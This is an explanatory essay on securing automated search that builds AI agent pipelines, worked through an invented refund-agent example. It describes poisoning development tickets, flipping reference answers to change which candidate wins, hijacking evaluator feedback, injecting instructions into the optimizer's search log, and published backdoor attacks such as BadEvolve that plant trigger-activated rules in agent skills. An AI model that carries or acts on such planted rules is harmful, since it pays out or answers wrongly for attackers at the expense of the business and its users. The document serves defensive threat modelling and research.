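# Compile-time security for agent pipelines assembled by automated search

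## How automated search assembles an agent pipeline

An agent pipeline is the material around a language model that turns it into a working agent: prompts, worked examples, stored instruction files, tool settings, and the code that controls which steps run and in what order. People used to write nearly all of this by hand and improve it by trial and error. Increasingly, a program does much of this work by trying many versions of the pipeline on sample tasks, scoring each one, and keeping the highest-scoring one.

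Compile time is the stage in which automated search builds the pipeline, and runtime is when the finished pipeline handles real requests. Compile-time security protects the first stage. It matters because a fault introduced during the search becomes part of the pipeline and can affect everyone the agent later serves.

In an invented example, an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. Its engineers collect 100 past support tickets, each with the customer's message, the order record and the employee's decision. A search program then writes versions of the agent and tests them on these tickets, counting a ticket as solved when the agent reaches the recorded decision. The top two versions are candidate A, which solves 74 tickets, and candidate B, which solves 71, so the shop releases A.

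### The search loop

Most search methods repeat the same few steps, whatever part of the pipeline they change.

1. **Propose.** The optimizer, a program that usually relies on a language model, writes a candidate, meaning one complete version of the pipeline. The first candidate is often a bare prompt from a developer.
2. **Run.** The candidate works on tasks from the development set, here the 100 tickets with their reference answers.
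3. **Score.** An evaluator gives each result a number, usually between 0 and 1. The evaluator may be a test, a formula or another language model acting as judge.
4. **Log.** The search program records the candidate, its scores, any written comments and its execution traces (messages, tool calls and tool results).
5. **Propose again.** The optimizer reads this search log and writes the next candidate.
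6. **Keep the best.** When the budget runs out, the program outputs the top scorer.

One complete run of the search, together with the pipeline that comes out of it, is a build.

The last step has a simple formula. Let $C$ be the set of candidates, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the tasks, and $r(c, x_i)$ the score of candidate $c$ on task $x_i$. The selected candidate $c^*$ is the one with the highest mean score:

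$$c^{*} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r(c, x_i)$$

In the refund build, $n$ is 100, each score is 0 or 1, and A wins narrowly, with a mean of 0.74 to B's 0.71. If the tickets were a random sample of the shop's requests, each mean would have a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, and another hundred tickets could well have put B ahead.

The shop uses all its tickets both to generate ideas and to pick the winner, which risks overfitting. Published methods usually use separate data for each step. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) takes execution traces from a training split, applies the formula above to a separate selection split, and uses a third split only to report the final result.

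*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the full loop of a prompt optimizer. GEPA picks an existing candidate, runs it on a small batch of tasks, and gives a language model the current prompt, the trace, the score and written feedback, such as a compiler error or a failed grading criterion. The model then rewrites one prompt. If the new version scores higher on the same batch, GEPA scores it on the selection tasks and adds it to the pool of candidates. The evaluator therefore influences the build through both its scores, which determine which candidates survive, and its written feedback, which the model uses to write new ones.

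To choose which candidate to revise, GEPA finds the candidates with the best score on at least one task, drops any that another candidate dominates, and draws from the rest with a probability that grows with the number of tasks each one leads. A candidate with a mediocre average can therefore be chosen because it leads on a single task. GEPA selects candidates this way because a search that always revises the current best one tends to get stuck.

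The loop improves whatever the score measures, good or bad. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by inverting the score, so that GEPA searched for an instruction that described the task correctly but made a model fail at competition mathematics. The instruction it found cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 76% to 10%.

### What the search can change

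*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) divides automated search methods into a search algorithm, an evaluation function and a search space, which is the set of pipelines the search can produce. The search space matters a good deal for security because a search that writes code can do more damage than one that only rewords a prompt.

**Instructions and examples.** *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential system, concentrated on worked examples. It runs a pipeline on training inputs, discards the runs that fail the metric, and searches over which of the successful ones to include in the prompt as demonstrations. Two rounds of this raised the score of a bare question-and-answer program using GPT-3.5 from 25.2% to 61.7% on a test of school mathematics. In the refund build, the same method could copy a customer's message word for word into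 the finished prompt.

Written criticism offers another way to revise a prompt. In *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), one model call criticises the output, further calls turn that criticism into advice for each earlier step, and a last call rewrites the text. In one example, a short instruction to think step by step became a paragraph about listing, adding and double-checking items, and accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. GEPA combines this kind of criticism with a pool of competing candidates. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it raised the average score over six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2, while TextGrad reached 59.1. GEPA's code repository now also offers adapters for tuning tool descriptions and the control flow of entire DSPy programs.

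Hu and colleagues let a language model program the agent itself. Their "meta agent" reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, writes a new agent in Python, tests it on validation tasks, repairs errors up to five times and adds the result to the archive. In their case study on visual puzzles, 25 rounds of search used only 20 validation questions. A search like this can run each candidate's code before anyone has read it.

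*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) organises the search as a tree in which each new workflow modifies an older one. It runs every candidate five times on the validation set to average out the model's randomness. The optimiser receives a record of which earlier changes helped or hurt, along with logs of predictions and expected outputs. AFlow averaged 80.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 67.2 for the method of Hu and colleagues.

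Both now serve mainly as baselines for newer methods. One of these, *FLOWBOT* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), alternates between revising a workflow's outline and revising the prompts inside it. When both systems used the same model, FLOWBOT averaged 84.8 and AFlow averaged 80.5. FLOWBOT spent about $48 on model calls to reach its best validation results, compared with $131 for AFlow.

**Skills from experience.** A skill is a stored instruction file, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent on a set of tasks and sorts the traces into successes and failures. Separate analysts each draft a change to the skill from one trace, and a final stage merges the drafts, favouring lessons that recur. On spreadsheet tasks, a large Qwen model scored 69.8% with the resulting skill, up from 48.3% with a human-written one.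 Trace2Skill is an exception to the formula above because it combines many lessons instead of choosing among competing candidates. A lesson therefore influences the final skill more by recurring across traces than by achieving the best score.

SkillOpt's optimizer proposes a limited number of additions, deletions and replacements to one skill file, and accepts the new version only if the selection score rises. It also records rejected edits and the loss each one caused, and later calls to the optimizer include that record. Yang and colleagues report an average gain of 23.5 points for GPT-5.5 in direct chat, using skills of 300 to 2,000 tokens produced by one to four accepted edits.

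Even a specialised optimizer may be unnecessary. In *AGL-SKILL*, Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that a coding agent given a metric but no other guidance outperformed published skill-optimization methods across five benchmarks. The choice of evidence still matters, because the content of a mined skill depends on which traces the mining agent sees and whether it knows which ones succeeded (*Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, 2026).

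These methods are in commercial use, including in customer support. According to GEPA's *use cases* page, the digital bank Nubank uses GEPA inside DSPy to tune the prompts of the language models that judge its support agents. Nubank then uses the judges' scores to guide changes to its production agents in five areas, including debt management. Dropbox's *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* describes similar tuning of judges for a chat product. At both companies the search tunes the judges first, so the output of one build becomes an input to later improvements.

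### Where the word "compile" comes from

An ordinary compiler turns human-written source code into a form a machine can run. Khattab and colleagues borrowed the word for automatic optimization. Their DSPy compiler takes a short program that declares what each step should do, a few training inputs and a metric, and returns the program with its prompts filled in. *Symbolic Prompt Program Search* (Schnabel and Neville, 2024) later defined compile-time prompt optimization as optimization that happens once, before deployment, so that the computation is spread over all later uses. Run-time optimization repeats for each input. Most of the paper's experiments used 100 training examples and 48 candidate evaluations, about the size of the refund build.

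*RobustFlow* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes automated methods that produce one workflow for a whole family of tasks, including AFlow, from those that write a new workflow for every request. Methods in the second group build their workflows at runtime, so they have no compile time in this sense.

"Compile-time security" is an analogy that extends the metaphor, not an established term. Two related papers use "compile" to mean something other than a scored search over candidate pipelines. In *Compiled AI* (2026), a language model writes fixed code once and then plays little further part in the process. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) uses compilation as a runtime defence, in which the agent's program determines which operations are available before a runtime model receives any website content.

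The analogy is useful because the search, like a compiler, produces output that people can store and inspect. DSPy's *Saving a program and reloading it* describes a small, readable file with the optimized instructions, examples and some metadata. The file omits the model settings, so it does not determine by itself how the agent will behave. A second format saves the entire program and contains executable Python.

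But the analogy fails in two important ways. A compiler is supposed to preserve the meaning of its source code, whereas the search uses data to choose the agent's behaviour. The 100 tickets therefore help determine that behaviour, as source code would, though hardly anyone would review them as source code. Repeated searches can also give different results. Xu and colleagues measured how similar in structure the workflows for the same instruction were, and AFlow averaged 0.60 on a scale where 1 means full agreement.

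### The inputs to the refund build

Many people besides the shop's engineers can write to the build's inputs, though the engineers may think of the build as their own work.

| Input | In the refund build | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Development tasks | 100 past tickets with order records | Customers, who wrote the messages; staff who maintain the records or choose the tickets |
| Reference answers | The recorded decision on each ticket | Support staff; contractors who correct labels |
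| Evaluator | Code that compares decisions, and a judge model that comments on replies | The shop's engineers; the judge model's provider |
| Starting pipeline | A short prompt and the refund policy | Engineers; the staff who maintain the policy |
| Tools and skills | Order lookup, a test copy of the payment tool, a skill from a public collection | Other teams in the shop; outside publishers |
| Models | One model for the agent, another for the optimizer | The model providers |
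| Optimizer | An open-source package, its dependencies and its configuration | The packages' maintainers; the shop's engineers |
| Search log | Candidates, traces, scores and comments | The search program; anyone with write access to the storage |
| Run settings | The budget, the choice of models and the random seed | The engineer who starts the run |

Customers cannot open the search log, but their words can reach it because traces include the tickets that the agent processed. The optimizer then reads those words as it selects what to write next.

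An attacker can target each of these inputs. Poisoning means planting or altering records that the search learns from, so that its output serves the attacker. A poisoned ticket might make the agent more likely to give everyone generous refunds. It might also create a backdoor, which is attacker-chosen behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

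A search that selects candidates by mean score can miss a backdoor, because the score reflects only behaviour that occurs on the development set. If none of the 100 tickets contains the trigger, a backdoored version of A can still solve 74 of them and be selected.

Researchers usually measure such attacks by their attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. If testers send the finished agent 50 tickets that contain the trigger but don't merit a refund, and it pays out on 20, the rate is 40%. The rate depends on what counts as success. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* reports both an intermediate rate, for attacks that influence the agent's behaviour along the way, and an end-to-end rate, for attacks that reach their final goal. In the refund case, an agent that drafts an unjustified payment and then stops would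 count only towards the intermediate rate.

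## What an attacker can reach while the search runs

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, what they can change, what they want, and whom the defender has decided to trust. Without one, nobody can check a claim that a search stage is secure, because it's unclear which attackers the claim covers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

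Three of the four goals listed for attacks on generative AI apply directly to the refund build. An attack on integrity would make the finished agent pay refunds that the policy forbids. An attack on availability might fill the development set with tickets that no candidate can solve, so that the search uses up its budget and returns a poor agent. Including another customer's address in a worked example inside the prompt would compromise privacy. The fourth goal, misuse, means getting round the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce, and matters less for an agent that only handles refunds.

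*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides a starting point for modeling the attacker's capabilities. It assumes an attacker who cannot touch the model's weights, its fine-tuning or the optimizer's code, but who controls some of the queries that the search uses and, in some cases, the feedback on the answers. A first threat model adapted to the shop might read as follows.

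The attacker is a customer who has filed up to ten of the 100 tickets. The attacker cannot see the prompt, the scores or the log, but may guess that the shop reuses tickets. The attacker wants the agent to approve refunds the policy forbids. The shop trusts its engineers, its model providers and the maintainers of its search software. The attack succeeds if the released agent wrongly pays at least five percentage points more often than an agent built without those tickets.

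The last sentence compares two builds because an honest build also makes mistakes. Since repeated searches differ, the shop would need several builds of each kind to tell an attack from chance. Zhao and colleagues use a harsher measure, the highest attack success rate at any step of the search minus the rate before it began:

$$\Delta \mathrm{ASR} = \max(\mathrm{ASR}_1, \dots, \mathrm{ASR}_N) - \mathrm{ASR}_0$$

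The measure uses the worst step because there is no standard number of steps, so a developer might stop there. It can overstate the danger for a developer who releases only the top-scoring candidate, since selection may discard the worst one.

Deciding which attacks to exclude from the threat model takes more care during the search than at runtime. *Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for securing web agents, excludes ordinary misleading content that would also fool a person. That is reasonable for an agent doing one task. But suppose a customer once lied convincingly about a broken vase and an employee gave them a refund. At runtime, the shop lost only the price of that refund. If the employee's decision becomes a reference answer in the development set, it also steers the search slightly toward pipelines that accept similar claims.

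### Seven channels into the build

The next table lists each route into the refund build as a channel. "Visible" means visible to a reviewer who checks that channel, though in many companies nobody checks it.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What a change can achieve | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | Customers, through their messages; staff and contractors, through the recorded decisions | Teaches the optimizer a false lesson or changes which candidate wins | Readable, but a plausible false ticket looks like the rest |
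| Evaluator | Engineers; the judge model's provider; any outside scoring service | Turns the whole search towards another goal | Poor for bare scores, better for written comments |
| Search log | The search program; anyone with access to the storage; customers and tools, through text that lands in traces | Misleads later rounds about what worked and why | Poor during the run, because the log is long and mainly a model reads it |
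| Optimizer model | The model's provider; whoever writes its instructions | Puts the attacker's text or code straight into candidates | Poor for a hosted model, good for the instructions |
| Tools on offer | Other teams; outside publishers of tools and skills | Adds hostile instructions or code, which may run during trials | Mixed, since a remote tool can change after review |
| Search software | Package maintainers; engineers | Alters scores, swaps the output or steals credentials | Good for pinned, reviewed code; poor for deep dependencies |
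| Stored output | Engineers; anyone with write access to the release storage | Replaces the agent after the search has finished | Good if the shop kept a trusted copy to compare |

Privacy rules can make it harder to notice a customer's influence on the development set and the search log. Zhao and colleagues point out that a vendor optimizing on sensitive customer data may see only the overall results and never the individual requests. Separately, a score on its own gives a reviewer almost nothing to examine.

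Tools can mislead even a reviewer who inspects them. *ATLAS* (2020), the US research nonprofit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, warns that an agent may receive a fuller description of a tool than the user interface shows. It also describes the "rug pull", in which a publisher attracts users with a harmless component, then sends a malicious update. This works because people tend to examine a dependency most closely when they first adopt it.

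### Four attackers, from least to most access

An ordinary customer has the least access, but the shop has many customers. Customers control the wording of their own tickets but not the decisions recorded on them. It is unclear how much one customer could achieve. Even in the more realistic of the poisoning tests by Zhao and colleagues, the attacker supplied a tenth of the queries, which would be ten of the shop's 100 tickets. A fraudster with several accounts might submit that many, if the shop happened to pick those tickets. A customer can also write text that imitates the evaluator's feedback, and so gain some of the influence of a channel that customers aren't supposed to have access to.

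A data contributor, such as a contractor who corrects labels, can also change the reference answers. When two candidates have close scores, very few changes can reverse which one wins. Candidate A solved 74 tickets and candidate B solved 71, so A got at least three tickets right that B got wrong. If each decision is either to pay or to refuse, reversing the recorded answer on one of those tickets takes a point from A and gives one to B. Two reversals make B the winner by 73 to 72. The contractor profits only if B pays out more readily than A, and needs to know which tickets A got right and B got wrong. They could learn this by reading the search log, which is a reason to restrict read access even for people who cannot edit anything.

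An outside evaluation service assesses every candidate in every round. An attacker who hijacks it can steer the search towards a harmful goal without changing the optimizer's written instructions to be helpful. Zhao and colleagues found in experiments that manipulated feedback was far more effective than harmful queries alone. The refund build is partly protected because its own code compares the decisions. The judge model's provider can still sway the optimizer through the judge's comments, but it cannot change the totals.

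An insider with broad write access can reach all seven channels and could also edit the finished prompt directly. Poisoning a ticket may still appeal to such a person because, unlike an edit, it leaves no difference between the prompt the search produced and the one the shop released. The engineer who started the run can then say truthfully that the search chose the wording.

Publishers of skills and packages are hard to place in this order. They are outside the company and may never see the shop's data, but their code can run inside the build, which gives them some of an insider's power.

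### How these attacks differ from runtime attacks

A runtime attack reaches the finished agent through the requests, web pages or tool results it handles. An attack on the search differs in its timing, the number of people it affects, and the final form of the attacker's text, though none of these differences is absolute.

**One record can affect every later user.** A customer who hides an instruction in a live request may obtain one wrong payment. If the same text changes the prompt during a build, it may affect every request until the next build, which is about 15,000 requests at 500 a day and one build a month. For this to happen, the optimizer must derive the lesson the attacker intended from the text, and the resulting candidate must still score well enough to be selected.

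Some runtime attacks have a similar reach. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks on long-term memory, where an agent stores experience from one session for use in later ones. One of these attacks, MINJA, planted records using only ordinary queries and had an average attack success rate of 76.8%.

**The optimizer paraphrases the record.** Suppose that in several old tickets the customer threatened to dispute the card payment and the employee gave in. The optimizer might write, "When the evidence is unclear, protect the relationship and approve the refund." Searching the prompt for phrases from the tickets would find nothing, and a manager might well approve of the sentence. Methods that copy past tickets into the prompt as worked examples are an exception because they keep the original text.

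Rewriting can also blunt an attack. When Zhao and colleagues ran a search on harmful queries with a helpfulness score, the optimizer wrote a more cautious prompt. Paraphrase can make untrusted text hard to trace at runtime as well as during the search. Jiang and colleagues warn that a running agent can lose the labels that mark such text when its model rephrases it.

**The attacker may be gone when the harm occurs.** A malicious customer files a ticket in March, the shop builds the agent in June, and the agent starts making wrong payments in July. By then the customer may have closed the account. The July records show honest people asking for refunds and an agent paying them, so an investigator needs the inputs to the June build to find the cause.

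This advantage is smaller for an attacker who wants money. An agent that is generous to everyone mostly enriches strangers, so a thief has to come back to collect, perhaps with a trigger phrase, which gives the shop a second chance to catch them. A vandal or a competitor doesn't need to return. Runtime attacks can also have delayed effects. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit best known for its lists of software security risks, describes memory poisoning that changed an agent's behaviour long after the first interaction.

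### Whether compile time is a separate attack surface

Memory attacks share all of these traits to some degree, so one can reasonably doubt that the search stage needs its own category. Zhao and colleagues argue that it does. They call prompt optimization a "distinct attack surface" because repeated updates can carry a small corruption from one step to the next, and because the search often runs apart from the safeguards around the deployed system. At the shop, for example, a filter might screen every live request while the 100 stored tickets go to the optimizer unscreened.

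Many web agents work in a loop known as ReAct, in which the model reads the current page, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Text that an outsider has planted in a product review therefore reaches the model at runtime, just before it decides what to do. Piet and colleagues want web agents to "compile and execute" instead. A coding agent acts as the compiler. It reads the user's request and the documentation of the website's functions, then writes a complete program before any page loads. An interpreter runs the program. Page content can fill in values or decide which existing branch the program takes, but it cannot add a new action. When a step needs judgement, such as deciding whether a review is negative, the program calls a language model that has no tools and returns only a value of a declared type.

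Six annotators reviewed the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, to see how widely this could apply. They judged that a fixed program could do 81% of the tasks without any model call at runtime, and the other 19% with such calls. None required the agent to change its plan midway. The annotators assumed that every site offers a complete and trustworthy set of functions, and they did not run an agent. Actual coverage is much lower. The discussion forum's existing programming interface supports only a third of that site's 129 tasks.

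The security of this design depends on a compile stage that never sees untrusted content, so the compiler tests its drafts on synthetic inputs. But someone must first build the functions for each site, and Piet and colleagues concede that a language model building them may read live pages, including reviews and advertisements. An outsider could then poison a function's code or description, which would affect every later task that used the function, even if the task's own program was compiled without untrusted content. Piet and colleagues therefore require people to write these functions by hand or validate them before use.

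The refund build cannot meet the same condition because it learns from customer tickets. The shop could still use part of the design by writing the control flow by hand and letting the search change only the wording of each step. A poisoned ticket might then bias a refund decision, but it could not add a tool call.

By contrast, Jiang and colleagues argue in their runtime supply-chain framework, published in February 2026, that agents shift the attack surface "from build-time artifacts to inference-time dependencies". Ordinary software has a finite list of libraries and binaries that a developer can check before release, but an agent collects many of its dependencies while it works. In their example, a travel agent reads a blog post about hotel discounts and then downloads the code library that the post recommends, which nobody could have vetted in advance. They divide the threats into a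 data supply chain (what the agent reads and remembers) and a tool supply chain (how it finds, loads and calls tools), and recommend runtime defences.

The framework's emphasis on runtime is fair for a live refund agent, which reads hundreds of new messages a day, whereas the build reads 100 tickets. But automated search fits neither side of the framework's contrast between static and dynamic supply chains. The refund build settles its dependencies before release, as ordinary software does, but those dependencies include natural-language text, and the search log feeds results back into later rounds, as in the dynamic case. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not compromise the system prompt, yet in a searched pipeline a customer may be able to change that prompt by filing tickets. They show that runtime exposure is large, but not how large the exposure is during a search.

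The optimizer is itself an agent, so when text in a log steers it, that is indirect prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it was given to process. The build is runtime for the optimizer, and known defences against injection apply. A sceptic could rightly object that the mechanism needs no new name. The difference is that the hijacked agent here produces another agent, which the shop will release to its customers.

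Agents that keep learning after release further weaken the distinction between build and runtime. If the shop rebuilt its agent every night, the tickets handled at runtime that day would become the next build's development set. If the agent saved a lesson after every ticket and used it on the next one, there would be no separate build. Jiang and colleagues describe the general pattern as a cycle in which an agent's outputs return as inputs, so the supplier and the consumer can no longer be told apart.

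The distinction still gives a defender a pause before release. No customer is waiting during a search, so the shop can spend hours on checks that would be too slow for a live request. It can run candidates against a test copy of the payment tool, compare the winner with the previous version, and keep the old agent if something looks wrong. A learning agent can recover some of this pause by holding new lessons in a queue. A-MemGuard, one of the defences in the review by Jiang and colleagues, takes this approach and verifies memory entries before the agent stores them. If an agent has to use each lesson immediately, the defender has to rely on runtime controls.

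### Where the official taxonomies place it

The main public taxonomies cover parts of the search stage without naming it. Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks on generative AI mainly into those on training, meaning pre-training and fine-tuning, and those on deployment. Their outline of how a company adopts a language model includes prompt engineering and evaluation, but they do not treat these as a stage of attack. They come closest when discussing supply chains, where they count "data collection and scoring" among the new dependencies that AI brings. A false reference answer in the refund build resembles their data poisoning if we stretch "training data" to include tickets that never change a model's weights.

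Two categories in the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, nearly fit attacks on the search. The first is agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, which would include a poisoned skill in the refund build. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises this category as compromised tools, prompts, plugins or agents that alter behaviour or expose data. The second, memory and context poisoning, would cover a corrupted search log if the log is treated as the optimizer's memory. OWASP's announcement explains the supply-chain category in terms of poisoned "runtime components", so a team that works from the announcement could easily overlook the build.

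MITRE's catalogue is the most detailed of the three. In its July 2026 release, the entry on tool poisoning covers a tool's description, code and responses, and explicitly includes agent skills. MITRE grades attacks by maturity and puts compromised agent tools in the highest grade, "realized", citing a poisoned tool server that stole private user data. The entry on published poisoned datasets covers only data for training or fine-tuning models, although its title suggests a broader scope.

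Two further entries describe lasting changes to an agent. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers an agent's memory and the earlier messages in a conversation. The other, on modifying an agent's configuration, includes changes to the system prompt and tool settings, according to the text that PromptRiskDB reproduces. That entry fits someone who edits the refund agent's stored prompt after the search, but it fits much less well when a customer's tickets lead the optimizer to write the same sentence. The customer never had access to the configuration, and the change arrived through the shop's normal release process.

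## Vetting the development tasks and examples

The development set exists before the search begins, so the shop can examine its 100 tickets before any of them does harm. A bad ticket can change which candidate wins by giving a point to one and not to another. It can also plant a rule in the text that the optimizer writes, so that later candidates carry an instruction nobody at the shop intended. (A ticket may contain a forged score too, but that is an attack on the evaluator's feedback.)

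An attacker who only changes which candidate wins is limited to the candidates the search would propose anyway, but one who plants a rule is not. When a search splits its data, the first attack needs tickets in the selection split, which affect the choice of winner, and the second needs them in the training split, where they reach the optimizer. The shop therefore has to vet both splits.

### How few tickets change the winner

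Suppose candidate A solved 74 of the 100 tickets and candidate B solved 71. Their results differ on 15 tickets, of which A alone solved nine and B alone solved six. Both solved another 65, and neither solved the remaining 20.

Each added ticket that only B solves closes the gap by one, so three produce a tie at 74 and a fourth makes B the winner by 75 to 74. Replacing a ticket that only A solved with one that only B solves closes the gap by two, as reversing a recorded answer does, so two swaps are enough. In general, overturning a lead of $L$ tickets takes either $L+1$ additions or more than $L/2$ swaps.

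A customer can't see A or B, but may guess that some candidates will be more lenient than others. The customer could then file requests that staff tend to grant out of goodwill, though the policy doesn't require it. Only a lenient candidate matches the recorded decisions on those tickets.

Public rankings can be just as fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. The new leader had lost to a much weaker model in both of the removed votes.

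A's lead was within the noise even without an attacker. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two systems ticket by ticket when both have worked on the same tasks. Let $d_i$ be 1 if only A solves ticket $i$, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The mean of $d_i$ is 0.03, and its square equals 1 on 15 of the 100 tickets, so the standard error of the gap is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.15 - 0.03^2}{100}} \approx 0.039$$

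or about 3.9 percentage points. The three-point lead is less than one standard error. Treating the two scores as independent would give 6.3 points, because it ignores the fact that both candidates find mostly the same tickets easy. For a three-point lead to equal two standard errors, the shop needs

$$n = \frac{4 \times (0.15 - 0.03^2)}{0.03^2} \approx 660$$

tickets. Even then, if A is truly three points better, its measured lead will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of clearing that bar takes roughly 1,300 tickets.

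The formula assumes that the tickets are independent, but ten tickets from one customer are not. Miller corrects for this by treating related questions as a cluster. On one reading test with several questions per passage, clustering tripled the standard error.

A larger set of tickets helps against an attacker as well as against chance. With 660 tickets, a three-point lead is about 20 tickets, and overturning it takes 21 additions or 11 swaps. The attacker needs roughly the same share of the set as before, but must plant about five times as many tickets. Running each candidate several times on each ticket, as AFlow does, doesn't help against an attacker, because a planted ticket keeps its full weight.

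It takes less work to decide in advance what happens when candidates are statistically tied. The shop could rule that the stricter candidate wins unless a rival leads by more than two standard errors. If A is the stricter one, the attacker then needs 14 added tickets instead of four, or six swaps instead of two. However, the shop will sometimes reject a candidate that is slightly better.

### Precedents in older kinds of search

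Researchers automated the search for neural network designs before anyone searched over prompts, and others have tried to poison that search. In *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked DARTS, which chooses a network's layout by trying it on labelled images. They retrained each chosen layout on clean data, so that any loss of accuracy came from the choice of layout.

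Carefully crafted poisoning that imperceptibly altered up to 10% of the images had almost no effect. The chosen layouts scored between 97.0% and 97.3%, against 97.2% without an attack. Random wrong labels did more damage. With 5% and 10% of labels wrong, the chosen layouts scored 96.2% and 96.4%, below the 96.9% for layouts picked at random. These differences are small, but they erased the benefit of searching.

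Coalson and colleagues suggest that the crafted poison failed partly because it conflicted with the search's own goal, with clean images far outnumbering poisoned ones. For the refund build, this is a reason to check the recorded decisions at least as carefully as the customers' wording. Their explanation also suggests that an attacker will do better with a goal that doesn't conflict with accuracy.

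*MetaPoison* (2020) attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its training process from the customer, and tried to make it misclassify one chosen photograph of a bird. Poisoning 0.5% of the training images succeeded more than 15% of the time, with little effect on validation accuracy.

Attackers can also add poor building blocks to the options the search considers, without changing the data, as *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search* (2021) proposed. In the refund build, the nearest equivalent is a bad tool on the list of available tools.

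### Planting a rule through the tasks

BadEvolve is the strongest published attack on agent search through its tasks. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it on four frameworks that learn skills from experience. The attacker copies 20 clean tasks and adds a trigger and a shared instruction to each copy. The agent works through the clean and poisoned tasks together, and the optimizer turns the results into skills. If the attack works, a skill contains the attacker's rule, and the trigger alone activates that rule in later tasks.

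The attacker refines the shared instruction beforehand. In each of five rounds, a language model rewrites it, runs the whole learning process on a stand-in agent, and identifies the stage at which the attack failed. The attacker undoes any rewrite that doesn't help but keeps a record of it so that the model avoids repeating it.

Lin and colleagues compared BadEvolve with two baselines. The first, TBA, is a hand-designed attack from *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026). The second, TextGrad-Poison, rewrites its instruction as BadEvolve does, but without a breakdown by stage, and it accepts every rewrite. In the main test, the attacker wanted the agent to add a harmless extra output whenever the trigger appeared, while still doing the task correctly. The victim agent ran on Kimi-K2.5 and worked on spreadsheet editing, questions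 about tables and questions about financial documents.

BadEvolve's mean attack success rate was 79.6%, compared with 37.6% for TBA and 27.8% for TextGrad-Poison. Accuracy on clean tasks fell by an average of 1.1 points. The table averages Lin and colleagues' results over the three datasets.

| Framework | How it changes skills | BadEvolve | TBA | TextGrad-Poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace2Skill | Merges lessons from many traces | 76.8% | 30.7% | 15.6% |
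| SkillGrad | Patches one skill and accepts every patch | 83.2% | 10.5% | 32.0% |
| SkillOpt | Patches one skill and rejects patches that lower a held-out score | 84.0% | 59.2% | 21.9% |
| A-Evolve | Keeps several skills, which the agent loads on demand | 74.6% | 50.1% | 41.7% |

The baselines' success rates ranged from zero to nearly 100% depending on the framework and dataset. Luo and colleagues, who developed TBA, also reported better results for it with the same model, averaging 60.6% on Trace2Skill and 66.7% on SkillOpt, though they poisoned half of their records and one of their three datasets was different. BadEvolve's lead may therefore be smaller in other conditions.

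**Answer corruption.** Lin and colleagues also tried to make the agent give wrong answers when it saw the trigger. On table questions with A-Evolve, the attack spoiled 80.0% of the answers that the Kimi agent otherwise got right, and 54.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy on questions without the trigger stayed within 0.2 points of its normal level. With Trace2Skill, the attack spoiled only 34.0% of Kimi's otherwise correct answers. This attack is closer to what a refund thief wants, but it requires control of the reference answers as well as the tasks. A customer would have to trick an employee into recording the wrong decision, whereas a contractor who corrects labels could enter it directly.

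The attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim uses. When Lin and colleagues prepared the attack on three other models and then used it against Kimi, it succeeded 84.6% of the time on average across two frameworks and two datasets. But they assumed that the attacker knows the learning framework and can read all the clean development tasks and a validation set. In their tests, SkillOpt used the same validation set to accept or reject patches. A customer of the shop would have none of this information, and nobody has measured how much weaker the attack would be without it.

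The 20 poisoned tasks were mixed with 40 or 50 clean ones, making up 29% to 33% of the final set. Matching that share in the refund build would mean adding 40 to 50 poisoned tickets to the existing 100. Lin and colleagues also tried between one and 40 poisoned tasks and found that the attack's success generally rose with the number.

TBA better shows the effect of a few poisoned records. Using SkillOpt, Luo and colleagues varied how many of the 40 records in a batch were poisoned. Five produced a 39.4% success rate, and 20 raised it only to 51.7%. Five in 40 is equivalent to about 12 of the shop's 100 tickets, which is still a lot for one customer to submit but not for a small group.

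### Why choosing the highest score does not remove the rule

A backdoored candidate scores as well as a clean one when no selection ticket contains the trigger, or when some do but the rule leaves the decision unchanged. If the attacker has corrupted the reference answers on tickets that contain the trigger, the backdoored candidate scores higher and the search ranks it above the clean one.

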